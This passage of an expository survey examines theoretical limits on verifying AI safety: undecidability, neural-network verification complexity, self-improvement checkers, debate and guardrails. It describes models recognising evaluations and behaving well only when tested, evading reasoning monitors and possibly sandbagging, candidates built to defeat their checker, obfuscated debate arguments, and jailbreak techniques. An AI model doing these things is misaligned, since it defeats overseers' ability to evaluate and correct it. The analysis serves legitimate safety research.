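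Gumbau Mezquita's chess example shows why exhaustive search fails. Chess has about 10^44 positions, too many to search them all. But players can prove that a particular position is a forced win in two moves, because they need to consider only a few of the continuations.

### "Genuinely safe" but unprovable

The same paper also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any theory adequate for reasoning about a general AI contains Peano arithmetic and is therefore incomplete. So there are cases in which "the AGI is genuinely safe" but the theory can't prove it.

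A consistent theory T cannot prove that some safe programs are safe, such as a program that searches for a contradiction in T and does harm only if it finds one. But Gödel's theorem only shows that T leaves some sentence unproved. It doesn't show that "this AI never does harm" is such a sentence for any AI that somebody wants to build. That would require showing that the AI's safety depends on a sentence that T cannot prove.

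Gumbau Mezquita's only reason is that the AI is general, meaning that it can compute anything a computer can. Generality isn't enough, because the AI that runs every program and only displays the results is just as general, and its safety is easy to prove. If one theory turned out to be too weak for a particular AI, people could look for a stronger theory that they also had reason to trust.

### Systems that change themselves

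Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. An update rule takes any program and produces its next version. The paper covers rules whose effect depends only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written. It also assumes that a program that never gives output counts as unsafe, both before and after the update, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.

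For any such rule, no checker can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safe or unsafe status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status after the update is itself a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes and is therefore no longer general. A small example shows this doesn't follow. Suppose programs answer questions with whole numbers, and call a program safe if it answers every question and never gives 7 as an answer. The update rule adds 2 to every answer.

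In this example, each update adds 2 to a program's answer, and a program is unsafe if it answers 7. A program that always answers 5 is safe now but becomes unsafe at the next update. This update rule meets all the conditions for undecidability, so no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will stay safe. But a program that always answers 0 will be updated to answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on without end. These answers are all even and 7 is odd, so one short proof shows that every version is safe.

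The theorem means that designers who allow unrestricted updates can't expect any checker to tell in advance, for every system, whether its next update is safe. Gumbau Mezquita describes two remedies. Designers can permit only certain kinds of updates, chosen so that a safe program always stays safe, but this limits how much the system can improve. Or they can stop the system after each change and check the new version before it runs. The system has to stay off during the check, because otherwise an unchecked version would be acting in the world, so if the check is slow, the system may be off much of the time.

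### Why real networks are hard to check

Neural networks make it easier to see which limits matter in practice. In a common kind, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Bollig gives an example that uses three ReLU neurons to compute the larger of two numbers:

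> output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

The last two terms add up to y. The first term is x − y if x is larger, and 0 otherwise. So the output is x if x is larger, and y otherwise. This proof has two cases and covers every pair of real numbers.

Bollig shows that a program can also decide whether any given ReLU network has a given property, as long as the property can be expressed using addition, multiplication by constants, comparisons, "for every" and "there is". The program translates each neuron into a formula with two cases, one for each way that ReLU can behave. The result is a sentence about real numbers with addition, and an algorithm can determine whether any such sentence is true. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because these networks have no loops and can't run arbitrary programs. So a checker can be both sound and complete even when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

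Such a check may take a very long time. For any given pattern of which neurons output 0 and which pass on their sum, the whole network is linear, and standard methods quickly determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons may have up to 2^300 such patterns, more than 10^90.

A cleverer method can often skip most of the patterns, but probably not for every network. Checking whether any input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, so a fast method for all networks would give a fast method for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. One is deciding whether conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together.

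Bollig shows how to turn this puzzle into a network. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 if none is. (For "not C", use 1 − c instead of c.) The network adds up these results for all the conditions. It also has an extra output for each input. For a, this is ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) − ½, which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. If there are 50 conditions, the puzzle has a solution exactly if the network can output a total of 50 while the extra outputs are all 0.

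*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws in earlier proofs that reachability is NP-complete. The problem is hard in the worst case even for very small networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with just one layer and simple specifications, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

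These results are about the worst case as networks grow. They don't imply that any particular network is hard to check, and the network that computes the larger of two numbers is easy to check. Every coNP-complete problem is decidable, so a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error, means at most that no checker is fast on every system. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) nevertheless cites such a result to support the conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible".

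Developers often round a network's weights to a few bits each to save memory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is about the individual bits. So in the worst case, the finite networks that run on real computers can be harder to check than idealised ones that use exact real numbers.

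People know much less about checking transformers, the networks behind most language models. In April 2026 Bollig knew of only a few works on verifying them, mainly about robustness, and described the general question of what is decidable for them as unexplored. Some idealised transformers can carry out any computation, so the halting theorem matters for them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that language models in use have a limited context window and limited numerical precision, so they cannot carry out every computation. The obstacle to checking these models is computing time.

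As with images, there are too many possible texts to try every one on a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 different texts of just 1,000 tokens.

A faster checker would still need an exact statement of what to check. Bollig remarks that if people could define exactly which pictures show a dog, they probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise dogs. People can define other useful properties exactly, such as that small changes to a picture don't change its label, or that a loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's gender. Nobody has a comparable definition of "does no harm". The reduction from halting avoids this problem by assuming that harm is a single labelled action.

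### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the limits on computing time with a limit on testing. The paper argues that no checker for AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. It can have any two of these properties:

- Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou are sound and complete for suitable networks, but may take exponentially long.
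- Some faster methods are sound but miss safe systems, or cover only a limited range of inputs.
- A checker that approves everything is fast and never rejects a safe system, but it is useless.

Agarwal illustrates the argument with a system that has one adjustable number, the threshold θ. The system takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 isn't. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a checker that tries only other inputs can't tell them apart.

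If a checker tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the results don't show what happens below 0.1. To be sound, it has to reject the system with θ = 0.04 along with the one with θ = 0.06. Agarwal proves that any n test inputs leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1). If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound checker must reject all the aligned systems in one half of it.

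But in this example, the checker could have tried the input 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, so the system is aligned. An output of 0 means the system is not aligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general bound avoids this problem because the boundary is set after the checker has chosen its test inputs, so the checker has to work without access to the standard it is supposed to apply.

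Checking is even easier if the checker can read θ, because it only has to compare θ with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and extremely fast. Agarwal's argument assumes that a checker can get information about a system only by trying inputs. A checker that reads the system's code or weights can reason about all inputs at once, as in the proof about the larger of two numbers.

Gumbau Mezquita makes the same assumption in a theorem about checkers that examine a finite number of inputs and approve any system that behaves well on them. For every such checker, one can build a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a problem for an outside auditor who can only send questions to a chatbot. But some checkers don't rely on trying inputs, so the theorem doesn't limit every checker that finishes, though the paper claims it does.

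A checker that can read a network's weights still faces a limit on computing time. Unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no checker can be sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks. If P = NP, a checker that reads the weights could quickly determine whether any ReLU network meets a simple specification, though Agarwal holds that the limit on testing would remain.

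Many checkers for neural networks save time by giving up completeness. One method starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If every value in the final range is acceptable, the network is safe on all those inputs. The ranges can be too wide because the method doesn't track how neurons depend on each other. For an input x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but the method treats the two terms as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, so it computes a range of −1 to 1. Developers can train a network so that rough ranges like these are enough to prove it robust, though this usually makes the network less accurate.

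## Can an overseer reliably judge a system that models or outreasons it?

The proof that no program can detect every harmful AI does not require the AI to know anything about its checker. An AI that can predict the checker's verdict looks like a harder case, because it could behave differently depending on whether it expects approval. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Brian Moser and colleagues, October 2026) formalizes this worry as a theorem about AIs that propose changes to themselves.

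### A candidate that does the opposite

An AI, program p, proposes program q as its replacement. A checker reads both programs and always finishes by either approving or rejecting the change. Moser and colleagues score a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q has the higher score. A sound checker approves only improvements, and a complete one approves every improvement.

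Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Because a program can use its own complete text, as Kleene proved, somebody who has the checker's code can write this candidate:

```
q:
    verdict = checker(p, q)
    if verdict is "approve":
        output 0
    else:
        output 1
```

If the checker approves q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the checker is not sound. If the checker rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the checker is not complete. So no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete. Logicians call this a diagonal construction, in which one builds an object that obtains a procedure's verdict on it and then does the opposite.

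Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem, since "scores higher than p" is a behavioural property. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that a given checker gets wrong. They formalised their main theorems in Lean.

A cautious developer loses very little in this example. A sound checker rejects q, which outputs 1, but a program that outputs 1 without consulting any checker is just as much of an improvement, and a checker can easily approve it.

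### Search, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that no search procedure that always finishes can return an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one, even if the procedure can read the program that generates the list. This task requires less than a correct verdict on every candidate, so a developer might have settled for it.

The list to be searched starts with a candidate q and continues with copies of the old program p. When q runs, it applies the search procedure to this same list, then outputs 0 if the procedure returns q and 1 otherwise. If the procedure returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. Otherwise, q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the procedure has either returned p, which isn't an improvement, or missed the only improvement on the list.

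Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a checker flips coins, always finishes, and gives the right verdict on every pair of programs with a probability of at least 2/3. Since it finishes however the coins land, it can make only a limited number of flips for a given pair. A program that uses no randomness could then run the checker on every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve if this is at least 1/2. That program would always be right, which is impossible.

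Developers can also keep the checker secret. An AI that lacks the checker's code can't write q in the way described above, but q still exists, so the checker still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy can become less effective over time, because an AI may learn to predict a hidden checker from its past verdicts or from leaked comments. The theorem doesn't address whether anyone can find the candidate that defeats a checker, which matters a great deal in practice.

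### How a time limit restores the guarantee

Now suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. A checker can run the old program and the candidate for T steps each and compare the results. It always finishes, and it is sound and complete for this score. If the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are also limited, the same method finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

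The candidate q no longer defeats the checker, because the checker runs for longer than any candidate may. To learn the verdict, q would have to run the checker, which would itself run q for T steps, and q has only T steps in total. So q runs out of time and scores 0, and the checker correctly rejects it. A candidate that predicts the verdict by some quicker method and then does the opposite also fails. If it acts within T steps, the checker's run of the candidate includes that action and the checker judges it correctly, so the candidate's prediction must have been wrong.

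The limit can differ between candidates, as long as the checker can calculate it in advance. Moser and colleagues extend the result to AIs that act in an environment step by step, provided that the numbers of steps, actions and possible observations are finite and the checker can calculate the exact probabilities and rewards. Such a check may be too slow to be practical. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ histories to consider.

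The guarantee covers only the score with the time limit. If q keeps running after T steps, it eventually finishes its simulation of the checker, finds that the verdict is "reject", and outputs 1. By the original score, the checker has missed an improvement.

### Updates that look better and are worse

A time limit can also mislead developers when nobody is trying to trick them. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise the score with the time limit while lowering the true score. Suppose there are six tasks, and the checker counts how many of them a program solves within the limit. The original program solves all six, but always just too slowly to count. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and fail at another:

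| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A checker that is sound and complete for the measured score approves all three updates, yet the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. This involves no self-reference, since none of these programs runs the checker, predicts its verdict or uses its own text. An honest developer who only wanted faster software could make the same mistake.

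With a somewhat longer limit, the score would have fallen from 6 to 5 at the first update, revealing the problem. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. But for any fixed limit, someone can construct a similar series with slower answers. It is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if an AI adapted its proposals to the schedule of these repeat evaluations.

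### Is a human overseer exempt?

According to *The Self-Improvement Problem*, the theorems do not apply to a checker that consults a human, because it is not a program that always finishes. This is true in practice, since the candidate q works by running its checker as a subroutine, and no program can run a human reviewer that way.

But the theorems are about which candidates exist, whether or not anyone can write them. Suppose a reviewer can read programs of any length, and some program could in principle compute the reviewer's verdicts, perhaps by simulating the reviewer's brain in enough detail. Then there is also a candidate that contains this simulation and does the opposite of what the reviewer decides. This candidate exists even if nobody knows how to write it, just as one exists when a checker is secret. It doesn't help that people are unpredictable and change their minds, because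 Moser and colleagues also cover checkers that use randomness or remember earlier cases.

Human judgement is exempt from these limits only if it is not computable. Lucas and Penrose argued that the mind does something no program can, but their arguments don't establish this.

Program length alone keeps real reviewers from being both sound and complete. Some good programs are too long to read in a lifetime, and a reviewer who approves only what they have read will never approve those.

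An AI can take advantage of its reviewers without simulating them exactly. If developers train it on people's approval, it gets a lot of information about what people approve. Whether this is dangerous depends on how often the reviewers are wrong, because a system that can predict their verdicts can look for the cases they get wrong. An AI can also learn in advance whether Lean's kernel will accept a proof by running the kernel itself, but if the kernel is correct, this knowledge doesn't help the AI get a false theorem accepted.

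Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a small example of harmless prediction. A search program had to repair simple logical programs until an exact checker accepted them. In the largest test, it needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker when it tried candidates blindly, and about 10 when it used the checker's feedback to rule out candidates in advance. It could solve the same problems either way, because better search did not change what the checker would accept. Lu warns that this kind of guarantee needs a checker known to be sound, and that repeated identical verdicts from a trained AI judge do not establish that it is sound.

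### Who supervises the supervisor?

If people can't keep up with an AI, they might ask another AI to supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a tower of AIs, each supervising the one below, only moves the problem up a level. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so an update could do harm in the part it doesn't see. To avoid this, the supervisor has to be a general AI too. But then it can also modify itself, and no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will still work properly after its next update. Another supervisor on top would have the same problem, so the highest level is always uncertified.

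Gumbau Mezquita applies this to debate and other proposals for weaker overseers to supervise stronger AIs, and concludes that the range between too weak and too strong "has no safe interior".

The claim about weak supervisors depends on the assumption that they can only observe how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor can also ask for a proof or an argument. Checking one can be far easier than finding it, so the supervisor doesn't have to match the system that wrote the proof. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97. Finding those two factors takes longer, and for numbers with many hundreds of digits nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. Similarly, HOL Light's 400-line kernel can check proofs that it could never have found.

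The claim about strong supervisors assumes that they rewrite themselves. The people in charge can forbid this, and a supervisor that stays the same can't go wrong because of an update. Even if a supervisor does change, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every system, while the supervisor's designers need a proof about just one.

Something at the top still has to be trusted without a supervisor of its own. This applies to every method of checking, including mathematical proof. How much it matters depends on what is at the top, because a few hundred lines of code are much easier to examine than a large neural network.

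But checking is easy only if the AI can supply something the overseer can check. Many safety claims have no known proof, and whether a contract treats a tenant fairly is not a mathematical question. Researchers have proposed debate for such cases.

### What a limited judge can settle through debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. Each AI gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner, the AI that gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. For example, if one AI recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about the passport delay or the express service beforehand.

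To estimate how powerful this could be, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program that has to run in time polynomial in the length of the question. If both debaters play perfectly, the questions that such a judge can settle depend on how much debate it hears:

| What the judge hears | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P: questions it can answer by itself |
| One claim | NP: questions such as "does this puzzle have a solution?", where it can check a proposed solution |
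| A claim and a reply | Σ₂P: questions such as "is there a plan that no objection defeats?" |
| A debate whose length can grow polynomially with the question | PSPACE: questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time |

Counting primes is a good example. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,499. She then has to state how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime.

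For all numbers of up to 300 digits, about 1,000 rounds would be enough, so the judge's job would still be manageable. The debaters' job would be unmanageable, because Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong, and counting the primes with the method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. Debate also doesn't get around the halting theorem or Rice's theorem, because a program with enough time can answer every question in PSPACE.

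### Why there are two debaters

Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that a judge who asks the right questions can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of a single untrusted AI. This requires a calculation that can be written out in full as mathematics, and human judgement does not come in that form. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million human judgements, and an error in any one would change it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that a judge with a single AI would have to recheck them all. In a debate, the opponent can point to the one that is wrong.

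*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest debater doesn't need unlimited computing power. One AI system, Alice, writes out all the steps of her reasoning. Another, Bob, accepts them or points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. People have to answer the same number of questions however long the argument is.

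The method can also handle questions that people disagree on. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks its method was flawed. She has to predict the fraction of people who would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the fraction who agree is close enough to her prediction. The method needs only a small number of raters, but only if slight errors in these predictions can't add up to a different conclusion.

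The judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made up of simple logical operations. If there are a billion operations, Bob needs about 30 bits to identify a wrong one. The judge reads those bits and three more, which give Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For the whole class of questions that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

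### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

The 2023 method works only when Alice can write out an argument that a person could check completely, given enough time. For a hard question, that argument may be far too long. Alice could instead divide her claim into smaller claims and expand only the one that Bob disputes, as in the prime-counting example, but this gives her a new way to cheat. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

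Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime. Alice divides the range that must contain its smallest factor into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, so he loses the debate even though he is right.

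*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob a different task. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's smaller claims, and Alice has to pick one where his probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say that each claim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can only guess, and she will probably pick a claim where Bob was off by only 10 percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little, and even less if she repeats the trick in the next round.

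They prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, without needing much more computing power than she has. How much more he may need depends on how many smaller claims she makes at a time. The bound on the size of Bob's program grows more than eightfold with each additional claim, so with ten claims it includes a factor of about a billion.

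An honest Alice can be sure of a good result only if she knows whether each smaller claim is true and her argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do is fairly stable, because it would still be true if a few of them turned out to be flawed. Bob can defeat a less stable argument, even a correct one, by giving low probabilities to many of its steps. The method therefore rejects some good arguments to avoid accepting bad ones.

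An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### What debate assumes

Chen and colleagues list three assumptions about the debaters: they have the right incentives, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues had hoped that training would produce truthful debaters because lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but they said that whether it is harder in a particular setting is an empirical question. They also considered an AI that hacks the program running the debate so that both sides win.

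Debate also requires a good enough judge. People tend to accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, and they may lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step separately.

One AI may be enough if the conclusion would stay the same even with some of the human judgements behind it wrong, say up to 1%. The judge can then check a random sample of 1,000 judgements, which would almost certainly include an error if more than 1% of them all were wrong. In Chen and colleagues' full method, the judge also has to verify that the AI asked people the right questions. This is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers, so the AI first has to commit to all its answers by sending short summaries of them, called checksums.

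In each of these theorems, a judge much weaker than the AIs reaches the right answer if the assumptions hold, so a weaker overseer is not bound to fail. Experiments have to test whether the assumptions hold for real AIs and real people. In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, a simple program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs from later experiments that used language models as both debaters and judges.

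### Obstacles that developers reported in 2026

Developers also face oversight problems that don't follow from any of these theorems. One is that AI models often recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take its awareness of evaluations into account. Apollo, an organisation that tested the model, gave a similar warning, quoted in the AI publication Transformer. Because the model so often recognised tests, Apollo did not consider its low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports still more signs that the model recognises evaluations.

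Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a badly behaved model can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-behaved model passes 99% of the time, and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. A pass is then about five times as likely from the good model, so it is useful evidence. But if the bad model recognises the test 95% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 96% of the time, and developers learn almost nothing from a pass.

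A model that behaves well only during tests resembles the candidate q, whose behaviour also depends on its checker. But q defeats its checker, however well designed, by computing the checker's verdict, whereas a model recognises a test from clues, such as an unrealistic situation, which developers may be able to remove. No theorem rules this out. The problem also varies between models, and it concerns how much people can learn from a test result rather than whether some theory can prove a particular sentence.

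A model may also be able to evade monitors that read the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could do so, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It saw no evidence that they were hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. But OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that if the model secretly tried to do worse than it could, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

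This kind of evasion isn't a consequence of the incompleteness theorems either. If a model takes a shortcut and leaves it out of its written reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss it. But the shortcut may still show in the model's actions or finished work, where developers can look for it.

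## Where do published arguments from incompleteness to AI's limits break down?

Many papers use Gödel's theorem or one of its relatives to argue that AI has some built-in limit. The mathematics is often correct, and the mistake comes in the step from the theorem to the AI. Five mistakes are common:

| Mistake | Simple example |
|---|---|
| Changing the subject | Nobody can prove how complex this text is, so nobody can prove that it is harmless. |
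| Reading "some" as "this one" | Some programs are safe but unprovably so, so this AI is one of them. |
| Reading "not all" as "none" | No checker can settle every program, so checkers are useless. |
| Reading an infinite result as a finite one | No program can settle infinitely many cases, so none can settle the cases that fit in a computer's memory. |
| Confusing proof with evidence | Nobody can prove this claim, so nobody has good reason to believe it. |

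### The proof of Chaitin's theorem

Two recent papers on AI safety rely on Chaitin's theorem. By this theorem, any consistent theory T with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic has a limit L such that T can't prove that any specific string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L.

For any number n, one can write a program that searches the proofs in T until it finds one showing that some specific string x has complexity greater than n, and then outputs x. Only n changes from one such program to another. Suppose the rest takes 10,000 bits. Writing down n = 1,000,000 takes about 20 more, so the whole program has about 10,020 bits.

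If T proved that some string had a complexity above 1,000,000, this program would find such a proof and output a string x. The complexity of x would be at most about 10,020. T can reproduce the program's run, so it would also prove this upper bound and contradict itself. A consistent T therefore proves no such statement.

Yet nearly all long strings are this complex. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, and each outputs at most one string. If somebody records 1,000,100 coin tosses as a string, the chance that any of these programs outputs it is less than one in 10^29. So people can be practically certain that the string's complexity is above a million, even though T can't prove it.

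### Guardrails against forbidden prompts

Companies that run chatbots use guardrails, such as filters and classifiers, to block requests for things like bomb-making instructions. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025, revised April 2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, argues that any set of guardrails will let some forbidden prompts through.

The paper defines the forbidden prompts of a policy Π as "the subset of all prompts that Π deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. A checker tries to verify truths about these prompts, such as "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". The paper's main theorem states that for every checker, there is a truth it cannot verify.

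The unverifiable truth in the paper's proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n," which is Chaitin's statement about complexity. It can be just as true of a harmless prompt as of a forbidden one, so the proof does not address whether a prompt is forbidden.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A simple filter blocks all of these prompts, even though there are infinitely many of them and no theory can prove how complex most of the long ones are.

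The proof also uses a program that goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length. Writing that program requires a method for telling which prompts are forbidden, and a guardrail could use the same method.

Real chatbots limit the length of prompts, so Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. One case in its proof is that short programs can output all the forbidden prompts. The statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is then false when x is any of these prompts. Vassilev observes that no checker will verify this false statement and counts the theorem as proved in this case. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and a sound checker is supposed to reject false ones.

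Vassilev's practical case doesn't depend on either theorem. Attackers hide harmful requests in poems or role-play, draw key words with keyboard symbols, or work up to the request over a long conversation. Some requests are ambiguous even to people. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. These are good reasons to follow the paper's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy to cover them.

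### Certifying that a decision follows a policy

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) names Vassilev's paper as a key inspiration but states its own assumptions more exactly than Vassilev's does. It encodes a single AI decision as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. For a self-driving car, the input might be camera images, the output a braking command, and the policy a minimum stopping distance.

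The paper assumes that compliant strings are fairly common. For some constant d, and for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m must comply. The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, a sound theory with checkable axioms proves no statement of this form:

> P(x) and the complexity of x is greater than n.

A theory with limit L cannot prove a statement of the form "P(x), and x has complexity above L", because the proof would include a proof of the second half, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant x whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x) to certify x. For example, a theory whose limit is below a trillion cannot prove "7 is prime and this string has a complexity above a trillion", but it can prove that 7 is prime.

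The policy "x ends in 0" is a counterexample to the conclusion. Exactly half the strings of each length comply, so the assumption holds with d = 1, and compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex. Yet a checker can certify any compliant string by reading its last bit. Similarly, random noise in a car's camera images can make x extremely complex, but checking that the car's speed is at most 50 km/h still involves only one number.

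Hasan recommends that each decision come with its own proof of compliance. This is good advice, and proof-carrying code already works this way. But the program that checks these proofs is a fixed verifier. If Hasan's conclusion were right for some policy, some compliant decisions would have no proof the program could accept, so the remedy would fail for them too.

### Can a set of rules be complete?

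Some AI developers train models on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. A popular objection, that Gödel's theorem prevents any set of rules from being complete, usually confuses two meanings of "complete". A theory is incomplete when it neither proves nor refutes some sentence, whereas people who call a constitution incomplete usually mean that it gives no guidance in some situations. It is easy to write rules that cover every situation, such as "refuse every request" or any list of permitted requests that ends with "refuse everything else". Writing rules that give good answers is much harder, but that is because words are vague and nobody foresees every case, not because of Gödel's theorem.

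Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a rigorous result about rules. An AI submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Whether such rulebooks can cover every case depends on the requirement:

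| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never takes a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| What it publishes does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

Running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes. The other two requirements, answering every request and not leaking secrets, are harder to test. If a program has not answered a request yet, it may still do so, and even after answering a million requests, it may never answer the next. Testers can check for leaks by running the program with two different secrets and comparing what it publishes. But if one run has published more than the other, the other may only be slower, so the difference does not prove a leak.

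Pérez-Acle also shows how to find a safe program that a given rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and takes the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't approve this program, so the program never takes the forbidden action and is safe. It is longer than the rulebook's checking code by a roughly fixed amount, 938 to 949 characters for four simple rulebooks.

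All three requirements have short, exact descriptions and lack only a general method of checking them. Pérez-Acle says the result does not make a short constitution useless.

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe program that the simulation could classify. Random programs may not resemble those an AI would submit, but the experiment suggests that the hardest cases are mostly designed to be hard.

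Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require programs to do something visible, such as publishing a signed record before acting. Once a program has complied, nothing it does later can undo that. Rules that something must never happen require the methods from the discussion of undecidability, such as sound but incomplete checkers and time limits.

### Must language models hallucinate?

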